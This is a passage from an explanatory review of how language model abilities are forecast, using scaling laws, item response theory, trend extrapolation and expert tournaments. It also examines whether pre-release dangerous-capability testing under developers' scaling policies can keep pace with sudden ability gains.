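Their third setting tests whether a prompting method will keep helping as models improve. They fitted separate curves to GSM8K scores for ordinary prompting, chain-of-thought prompting, and self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. The curves give 6%, 17% and 18% at the ability of Llama 2 7B, and 17%, 61% and 66% at that of Llama 2 70B. The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting therefore grows much more with scale than the benefit of the extra sampling. They again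 fitted the curves to the 47 smaller models, and the curves remained accurate on the larger ones.

### Predictions registered in advance

Researchers can tune a method until it predicts the models they already have. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By 1 September they had 20 new models from eight families, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which took over 400 times as much compute to train as the largest model in the main fits.

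The formulas for the four emergent tasks gave accurate predictions for the new models. On GSM8K, the forecasts were reasonable with chain-of-thought prompting and somewhat off with ordinary prompts, though still better than forecasts from compute. The method also beat compute on three newer and harder benchmarks, although Ruan and colleagues fitted those curves afterwards. They left out two other new benchmarks because no existing model did well enough on them for a curve to be fitted.

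This check on new models is better evidence than most forecasts of abilities have, but some of the agreement was easy to achieve. The subtraction formula gives 99.9% for any model as capable as Llama 2 70B, so a strong new model could hardly have contradicted it. The tests on unscrambling words and on Persian are more informative because the curves there still had far to rise. The check used the new models' benchmark scores, so it confirms the relation between benchmarks and tasks but does not show whether anybody could have predicted those scores from compute.

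### Skills shared across families

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, try to forecast a larger model before anyone trains it. They also assume that a few hidden skills produce all the benchmark scores, but they tie the skills directly to size and data:

skill k of a model in family i = α_ik + β_k·(log s, log t, log s × log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The last term lets the benefit of more parameters depend on the amount of text. Each benchmark score is then a weighted sum of the skills passed through an S-shaped curve with a floor for guessing.

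Model families share the slopes β_k and differ only in their starting levels α_ik, so one model is enough to estimate a new family's starting levels. In the invented example, both families gain 20 per tenfold increase in compute, so a forecaster could have predicted B3 from B2 alone, using the slope from family A.

Maia Polo and colleagues fitted this formula to 30 model families and 12 benchmarks. They tested it by hiding the larger models of one family at a time and predicting their scores from the smaller ones and the other families. The errors were similar to or lower than those of a formula that also used size and tokens but had no shared skills. The weak point is the assumption that slopes are equal across families. Ruan and colleagues found that the Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text, began to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting much earlier than other families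 but then improved more slowly with scale.

A single predicted score also doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each model family its own hidden variables and includes a range with its forecast for an untested model. It uses the scores of hundreds of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking.

### Borrowing from educational testing

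Examiners face a similar problem when students sit different versions of a test. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, handles it by giving every student an ability θ and every question a difficulty z. The probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(d·(θ − z))

where d sets how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. With d = 1, a student of ability 0 has a 12% chance on a question of difficulty 2, and a student of ability 2 has a 50% chance. Once examiners know the difficulties, a few well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a student's ability and predict the score on questions the student never saw.

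In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models by letting ability rise with the logarithm of compute, θ = a·log C + b. A model's predicted benchmark score is the average of p over the questions. They use the probability the model gives to the correct option, which carries more information than a right-or-wrong grade.

The data came from 25 mixtures of training text, each used to train models of 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They covered 6,612 saved models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Five mixtures were used to estimate how difficult the questions were. For the other 20, the method chose only 50 questions per benchmark and used smaller models to predict which of two mixtures would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model.

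It did as well as the ordinary two-stage method, which used every question, on MMLU and the two ARC science tests, and better on four other benchmarks. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to those benchmarks having questions of nearly equal difficulty, which separate models poorly.

Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) presented the result in May as a cut of up to 99% in computational demands, with lower training costs. The paper itself gives the figure as 99.9%. But 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks is 500 of the 37,682 questions, or 1.3%, so the reduction is nearer 98.7%. It also applies only to the computation used for testing. Researchers still have to train every model, and the calibration needed the answers of about 1,300 saved models to all the questions.

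Another of their results matters more for predicting new abilities. Truong and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used it to predict how scores on the harder half would rise with scale. The forecasts were close, and abilities measured on ARC-Easy also predicted scores on ARC-Challenge. However, the difficulties of the hard questions were estimated from models that had already answered them. If the ablest model so far gets a question right less than 1% of the time, the question's difficulty is at least 4.6 units above that model's ability (with d = 1), but the gap could be 5 units or 50.

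Truong and colleagues' smaller study of repeated attempts, which used 12 models and 120 questions, has the same problem. Their method predicted the chance of at least one success in many tries more accurately than the usual method, but they first removed the questions that models almost never answered correctly.

### Biases in a sample of public models

All these methods assume that a benchmark score means the same thing for every model. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that contamination could break this assumption. In the invented example, suppose leaked questions raise B2's exam score from 54 to 64. Its component rises from 30 to 38, and the forecast for the harder task from 10% to 21%, even though the model's ability has not changed. Deliberately training a model on a benchmark's style of question would have the same effect.

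Developers' choices about which models and scores to make public can also bias comparisons. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites evidence that selective reporting by commercial developers has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Bias can also arise before release. If a developer trains several versions and releases the one with the best benchmark scores, part of that version's lead is luck on those benchmarks, and it will tend to do worse than predicted on tasks that weren't used to choose it. No one can measure this bias without the unreleased versions.

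The models in a sample are not independent. Ruan and colleagues' 77 models come from 21 families, and eight are Pythia models of different sizes. Kearns argues that the main component of their benchmark scores mostly tracks model size. The components also fit errors in the scores as if they were differences in ability, so they match the observed benchmarks well but predict new ones less well. Kearns's alternative makes ability depend on size and allows for errors in each score, and it predicted held-out tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard more accurately. A component that tracks size can still forecast well while developers mostly scale up similar recipes, but it won't help much in telling apart two models of the same size with different strengths.

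Small samples make these problems worse. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) examines whether public scores can predict how much AI systems improve at physical tasks over repeated rounds of refinement. It reports that the scores are informative about both the size and the timing of the gains. But it compares only six systems, using 17 selected benchmarks, and with more predictors than systems, some strong correlations are bound to appear by chance.

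### Abilities that no earlier model had

Principal component analysis keeps the large differences among the models it is fitted to, so an ability that all of those models lack can't influence the components, however important it becomes later. Suppose the invented example had a third benchmark, on which all five older models scored 0 or 1 out of 100. The scores would hardly vary, so the benchmark would get almost no weight. If B3 then scored 60 on it, S would barely change, and neither would any forecast based on S.

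Benchmark scores also have a maximum, which limits the forecasts based on them. For a model with perfect scores on all seven benchmarks in the AgentBench formula, the predicted result would be 62% of the maximum, and the AgentBoard formula would give 59%. GPT-4 already scored 95% on HellaSwag and 96% on ARC-Challenge in 2023. Once a model's benchmark scores are near the maximum, its forecast stops rising even if it keeps improving as an agent. A forecaster can add harder benchmarks, but must then refit the curve to models with scores on them.

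## Which forecasts of frontier models' abilities came true?

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on models whose scores they could already look up. A forecast is stronger evidence if it was made before the result existed. Few such forecasts exist for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Meta made one for Llama 3, and Ruan and colleagues published their formulas months before checking them. Other forecasters have relied on results from smaller models, on trends over time, or on expert judgement.

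### Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller models

GPT-4's training run was too large for OpenAI to tune by trial and error, so the company developed training methods that behave predictably at different scales, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). To check these methods, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training text. It made the forecast by fitting a power law in training compute, with a floor, to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way.

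OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Averaged over a set of problems, pass rates approximately followed

average of −log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose that k is 0.1, and that the average is 1.2 for a model with a thousandth of the planned compute. Using a thousand times the compute halves it to 0.6. Undoing the logarithm gives a pass rate of 30% for the small model and 55% for the large one. These are geometric means, which can be well below the ordinary average. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% average 50%, but their geometric mean is 30%.

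| Who and when | Data | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, soon after GPT-4's training began | Loss of models with at most 1/10,000 of the compute | GPT-4's final loss | Very close |
| OpenAI, before GPT-4's training ended | Pass rates of models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute | Pass rates on six groups of HumanEval problems, sorted by difficulty | Close on five groups, too high on the easiest |

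The HumanEval forecast covered only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because OpenAI couldn't estimate lower pass rates. This excluded the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would have been most likely to show up. The forecast was of how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

Outsiders can't check much of this because OpenAI published plots without the underlying numbers, showed results for only one of the six groups, and withheld GPT-4's size and training compute.

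OpenAI also gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of an ability that is still hard to predict, because GPT-4 reversed the decline seen in its earlier models. Nobody had registered a forecast, so this isn't a failed prediction.

### Why training compute predicts less than it did

The GPT-4 forecasts worked partly because GPT-4 differed from related smaller models mainly in scale. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and much of the progress came from that increase. OpenAI increased pretraining another tenfold for GPT-4.5 but soon retired the model. Since then, developers have concentrated on training pretrained models further with reinforcement learning.

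The research organisation Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was focusing on post-training. A forecaster who put both figures into a scaling law would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker. The total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But scaling laws have no term for experiments that improve training methods.

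Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, used OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare reinforcement learning with inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer. He found that a developer typically had to increase reinforcement learning about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference.

Developers could greatly increase the compute used for reinforcement learning because they started from a very low base. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 0.1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning a hundredfold adds 9.9 units, or about 10% of the total. The next hundredfold increase adds 990 units, nine times everything used so far. If each hundredfold increase produces roughly the same gain in ability, the first gain adds little to total compute, while the second may be unaffordable. Ord expects such increases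 to become impractical soon, so that further gains would depend on models writing longer reasoning.

A model's measured ability also depends on how much computation it may use, as AISI's tests of agents showed. The institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of cyber tests and up to 100 million in another, and its researchers think the recent models would do better still with more than 100 million. Different tools or supporting software also change the result.

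Changes to the training recipe further weaken the link between scale and ability. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, reports that the mid-2024 models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.6 were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 but performed about as well or better. They made up the difference with better data late in training and with fine-tuning on synthetic text and human feedback. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Some people suspect that it lacked the other companies' improvements in method.

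The scaling laws for pretraining may still hold. tmychow extended the earlier trend to cover the tenfold increase in pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 and found the model on or above the line. A pretraining forecast can still be right about the pretrained model, but it is now less informative about the product that people use.

### Extending trends over time

A trend in the best results by date includes every source of improvement, so forecasters can use it without knowing how developers trained their models. This is useful when developers publish little, but the trend holds only while the combined rate of improvement stays the same.

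AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need. At 80% success, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on AISI's cyber tasks was 16 minutes. AISI then estimates how many months the best models take to double their horizon.

| Who and when | Data | Prediction or trend | Outcome |
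|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Best models' results on cyber tasks | Horizon doubles every 8 months | Growth was faster |
| AISI, February 2026 | The same tasks, with models since late 2024 | Horizon doubles every 4.7 months | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend |
| AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | Best score so far, 72% | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
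| AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | Coding time horizons measured by METR | A curve rising through 2027 | 66% of the pace on the published graph, 104% of the pace after a correction |

AISI's two estimates imply very different growth over a year. A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows 2.8 times, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9 times. AISI offered neither curve as a forecast, and writes that the fit "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But anyone planning cyber defences around the 8-month figure would have expected far slower progress than occurred.

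The February estimate had looked stable because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. Leaving out models one at a time shows whether the trend depends on a single unusual model, not whether it will continue, and the next two models did not follow it.

AISI cannot say by how much they broke it, because its tests had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. A later version completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version, and was the first model to complete a second simulated attack. A trend drawn through model releases would miss this kind of improvement, since both versions have the same name.

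The AI 2027 scenario erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred in 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this detailed story in April 2025, basing it on trends and a good deal of judgement. In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed.

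The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise by 13 points in a few months, but it rose by 2.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue, on the other hand, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted for its leading company.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the group averaged within categories first, which gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The result for time horizons depends on which forecast is graded. The graph that AI Futures Project first published contained an error, and actual progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed. Progress was slightly ahead of a corrected trajectory from the same model. The published graph is the fairer basis for judging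 what readers were told, but the corrected trajectory is a better test of the forecasting method.

Later in 2026 the same forecasters raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. By then they had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise may not mean that progress had caught up.

### Asking experts and forecasters

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores over the next four years on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The Forecasting Research Institute has since run a tournament and a regular panel that include AI questions. The table also gives median forecasts from an AI Digest survey of 421 people, as reported by Epoch AI.

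| Who and when | Result at the time | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters, August 2021 | 6.9% | MATH, June 2022: 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind forecasters, August 2021 | Scores up to August 2021 | MMLU, June 2022: 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind forecasters, July 2022 | 67.5% | MMLU, June 2023: 72.5% | 86.4% |
| AI Digest survey, around the start of 2025 | 35% | Cybench (security competitions), end of 2025: 62% | 82% |
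| AI Digest survey | 24.5% | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025: 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | 24% | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025: 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | 0.61 | RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025: 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | 71.7% | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025: 88% | 80.9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, November–December 2025 | 1 problem in 15 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026: 14% | At least 33% |
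| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | 1.5 hours | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026: 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

The 2022 forecast for the MATH benchmark was the furthest off. Forecasters had expected a score of about 52% by June 2025, but Google's Minerva reached roughly that level three years early. Google had trained it further on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, and it wrote out its reasoning and took a majority vote over many answers. The published results at the time of the forecast came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without these methods, and extrapolating from them would not have shown that these methods would be used.

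Google published the result on the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. A publication date can therefore greatly affect how wrong a forecast appears, especially when progress comes in large steps.

Poor incentives were probably not the main cause of the low forecasts. Payments on Hypermind averaged about $20 per question, and the site limited how wide a range some forecasters could give. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026 with no such limits. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

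Steinhardt's own forecasts, made in July 2022, were much better. The June 2023 scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Looking back, he thought that about 11 points of the gain on MATH came from GPT-4's greater scale and more efficient training, and about 8 from fine-tuning it on step-by-step solutions, which OpenAI's researchers had done only to standardise the format. He had considered better step-by-step reasoning but not this kind of fine-tuning, and he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text. His forecast was right partly because some of his errors offset one another.

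The 2022 tournament included 169 people, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters, who have strong records of forecasting on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. On four AI questions, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The least expected result was an AI's gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

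These forecasters expected far too much from green hydrogen and from machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the group's median forecast did not clearly beat it. This is weaker evidence about AI benchmarks, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which such a rule tends to predict well.

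More recently, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Five successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still wrong by the question's terms, because the question counts the best published score.

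The panel's forecast for time horizons will not be settled until the end of 2026, but one model came close to it within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. While the survey was still open, METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

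The experts' forecast implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of the year, or a doubling about every 7 months. AISI estimated that METR's horizon had recently been doubling every 4.2 months, excluding Mythos Preview, which would give about 6 hours by the end of December. The experts had therefore predicted a slowdown, but the next model was ahead of even the faster trend.

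Forecasts of dangerous abilities also have a mixed record. Respondents to the AI Digest survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose from low to medium. The median was 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that rating also rose, from medium to high. Epoch AI concludes that many respondents were right to doubt that models would invent new threats but underestimated how much models could help people with little training.

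### Do the errors lean one way?

Apart from AI 2027, most forecasts with large errors underestimated progress. In the last table, six of the ten forecasts were clearly too low, two were almost exact, one was too high and one is still open. In mid-January, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast software time horizons for the end of 2026, and by early March the forecast already seemed too conservative.

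These errors are not all independent, because MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the institute's tournament, and the same few models caused the surprise in both. Some forecasts were also too high. Hypermind's forecasters expected 70.4% on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, but the best score was 66.6%. The AI Digest respondents expected faster progress than most people do, and half predicted that machines would be better and cheaper than humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts on benchmarks were often close. The evidence suggests that general forecasters and expert panels tend to underestimate progress, but it does not justify raising every forecast.

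Forecasts may be too low partly because most forecasting questions are about the best published score, which is a maximum over many models. Suppose ten models each have a 20% chance of solving any problem in a set of 15. If their results were independent, any one model would solve five or more problems about 16% of the time, but the best of the ten would do so about 83% of the time. A forecaster who thinks about a typical model will therefore guess too low, even with a perfect estimate of its ability.

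Accuracy over a few years is also weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

Forecasting looks easier in hindsight than it was. After Minerva succeeded, it was easy to argue that forecasters should have allowed for better prompting and more mathematical text. But when Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Explanations of why a model failed can also look wrong in hindsight, as OpenAI's explanation of GPT-3's failure on Word in Context did once PaLM succeeded. Steinhardt believed that typical machine-learning researchers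 would have done worse than his forecasters in 2022, but he had no registered predictions from them to compare.

The choice of what to publish is a harder problem, because outsiders can't correct for it. If ten developers each forecast a new model's score with a 30% chance of being close, and only the successful ones publish, readers will see about three forecasts, all accurate. Nobody knows how many failed forecasts developers have kept to themselves, so OpenAI's success with GPT-4 can't show how often such forecasts work.

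Developers also choose which test results to release and when. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because they might attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this expectation helps explain why the median forecast was 20 points too low. One participant in the Hypermind and institute forecasts skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. A sudden rise in the best public score may therefore reflect when a company published a result rather than when its model gained the ability.

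Benchmarks may favour the abilities that improve fastest. They mostly contain well-specified tasks with answers a program can check, and Wildeford notes in *GPT-5* that reinforcement learning helps models most on those tasks. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still overestimate how well a model will handle the less clearly defined problems people bring to it.

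## Can testing before release be relied on if abilities can jump?

Because forecasts of new abilities are often wrong, the companies that build frontier models rely mainly on testing. They train a model, test it for dangerous abilities, and add safeguards before release if the tests show it is dangerous enough. In 2023 Anthropic described this as an if-then rule. If a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not release it or train a stronger one until particular safeguards are in place. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had first suggested such policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months of Anthropic.

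The "if" in the rule is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company describes in advance. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reaches this threshold, or Anthropic can't show that it is safely below it, the company must have stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's parameters.

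Testing before release protects the public only if four assumptions hold:

- The developer tests often enough to notice an ability before it becomes dangerous.
- The testers bring out about as much ability as users and attackers later will.
- The abilities they test for are the ones that turn out to matter.
- A model can't do serious harm before its release.

### How an ability can grow between two tests

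Sudden jumps threaten the first assumption most directly, but an ability can slip between two tests without any jump. Take an invented dangerous task on which the success rate follows a smooth logistic curve:

success rate = 1/(1 + exp(−5(x − x0)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, x0 is the value of x at which the model succeeds half the time, and 5 is the slope. At a success rate of 5%, 5(x − x0) equals −2.94. To reach 50%, x must therefore rise by 2.94/5 = 0.59, which means multiplying compute by 10^0.59, or about 3.9.

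Until February 2026, Anthropic's rule was to test a model thoroughly after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. On the invented curve, a model could succeed 5% of the time at one such test and 52% at the next. The table gives the result for other intervals. Its third column is the success rate at which a developer must act to be sure that the next test won't find a rate above 50%. The last column is the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate.

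| Increase in compute between tests | Next result, if the last was 5% | Rate at which to act | Attempts needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 19% | 18% | 15 |
| 4 times | 52% | 4.7% | 63 |
| 6 times | 72% | 2.0% | 149 |
| 10 times | 89% | 0.7% | 447 |

Acting at a lower success rate provides a safety margin. The margin works on this curve, but it takes more testing as the interval grows, because the developer has to detect an ability that the model almost never shows. If the true success rate is 4.7%, a tester who makes only 10 attempts would see no successes about 62% of the time. Each attempt at a realistic dangerous task may take hours.

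The slope matters as much as the interval. With a slope of 5, close to the steepest of the four BIG-Bench tasks that Ruan and colleagues fitted, a model's score rises from 10% to 90% with about 7.6 times the compute. Two-digit multiplication, another of the four, had a slope of about 2.2, so a fourfold increase in compute would raise a score of 5% only to 17%. Nobody knows which of these curves a given dangerous ability will resemble.

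A proxy measure can give an earlier warning if, for example, success on an easier version of the task follows the same curve but needs only a tenth of the compute.

| Test | Compute, relative to the first test | Success on the dangerous task | Success on the easier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3% | 28% |
| 3 | 16 | 5% | 89% |
| 4 | 64 | 52% | 99% |

A tester who makes 20 attempts at the dangerous task would almost certainly see no successes in the first two tests, and would have a 36% chance of seeing none in the third. In the fourth, about half the attempts would succeed. Progress on the easier version is clear by the second test, when reaching 50% success on the dangerous task would still take more than 15 times as much compute. But the tester can calculate that figure only if they know that the two curves are a factor of ten apart. Scoring by milestones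 and forecasting rare behaviours have the same difficulty.

Poor elicitation has the same effect as a missed test. If better prompting or extra training lets attackers improve a model's performance as much as a fourfold increase in compute would, a model that scores 5% in the laboratory will succeed 52% of the time for them. Under version 2.2, Anthropic therefore had to test models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and to allow for the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. The company said it was very difficult to estimate how much later techniques would improve performance.

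### Sudden jumps and unnoticed growth

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022, before any developer had a policy like this, that abrupt changes make it hard to assure the safety of large models, because a harmful ability could appear in a large model and be absent from every smaller one its developer had studied. In their experience, performance jumped on only a minority of tasks, but such jumps were not especially rare. They wanted researchers to find out which kinds of tasks show jumps and whether anything predicts the jumps in advance. They also recommended tests that search across many prompts for unknown abilities, since fixed tests measure only known ones.

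Schaeffer thought the metric-artifact argument removed much of this worry. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he said of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The invented curve partly supports him. It has no sudden jump, so a tester with enough attempts or a good proxy would get a warning. But a model on the same curve can still go from rare to frequent success between two scheduled tests, so the warning depends on someone choosing the right measure and using it in time.

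CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes this objection in an explainer on emergence. Researchers devised the smoother metrics for arithmetic only after they had seen the jumps, and doing this in advance is harder for a complicated task. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. The models of the time did not seem to help. It isn't obvious what quick, continuous measure would show how much larger a model would have to be before it helped.

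Trials like RAND's are also slow. According to CSET, the trials that measured GPT-4's usefulness for biological weapons took almost a year after its release to design and run. Even a thorough test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since a failure may mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt. The mirage paper had nevertheless already influenced policy discussion. The science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the paper had "debunked" the earlier claims about emergence, which overstates its conclusion, since it left open the possibility that language models could have emergent abilities.

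Abilities that nobody tests for can grow gradually and still surprise people. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. No one had designed the models to do this, and the researchers chose the task because they thought nobody should use a language model for it. Accuracy rose with size until a 52-billion-parameter model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. When the description included the defendant's race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. More frequent testing would not have revealed this before the researchers thought of the test.

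Developers can reduce the risk by limiting where people can use a model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should deploy systems only in conditions where they are predictably safe. It compares six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so passengers could avoid those conditions, while the failures of others follow no simple pattern. The average score on a pre-release test would not distinguish them.

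This rule works well for cars but is harder to apply to a model that accepts any text. The video game *AI Dungeon* used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy stories, and Ganguli and colleagues describe how players got it to discuss any topic they liked. A developer that releases a general model for one purpose has to assume that people will find other uses for it.

### Test frequency, margins and forecasts in the rules

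Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began by tying their tests to increases in compute, but later dropped the numbers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase. On the invented curve, the next test would find a success rate of 19% after a twofold increase, 52% after a fourfold increase and 72% after a sixfold increase.

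Anthropic found it hard to keep to the numbers in its policy. The first version compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it", because the higher safety levels were for models that nobody had built yet. The policy included a sixfold buffer to leave room for further scaling between a passing result and the threshold. The October 2024 entry on the company's public page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists where it had fallen short in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic methods such as chain-of-thought prompting. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't give such predictions with confidence.

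The company judged that the missing buffer posed minimal risk because abilities were improving "more smoothly with scale" at the time, and said it might need quantitative predictions later. This is only partly reassuring, because even a smooth curve with a slope of 5 would use up a fourfold interval.

The revised policy of October 2024 dropped the sixfold figure and a rule that set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. It also allowed six months of improvements after pretraining to accumulate between thorough tests, instead of three. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. On the invented curve, two rounds of 15 attempts at twofold intervals would be as effective as 63 attempts at a fourfold interval, so frequent testing would take less effort if effort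 depended mainly on the number of attempts. But in the trade-off Anthropic describes, every round takes staff time away from improving the methods.

Version 2.2 kept the fourfold trigger and required Anthropic, at each thorough assessment, to estimate informally how much the results would improve by the next round through further training and better elicitation. Anthropic described these estimates as open research questions and aimed to make them reliable enough to use in judging risk. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. In the first table, for example, cutting the interval from fourfold to twofold lowers the next result from 52% to 19%.

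In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system, explaining that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automating AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and more subjective.

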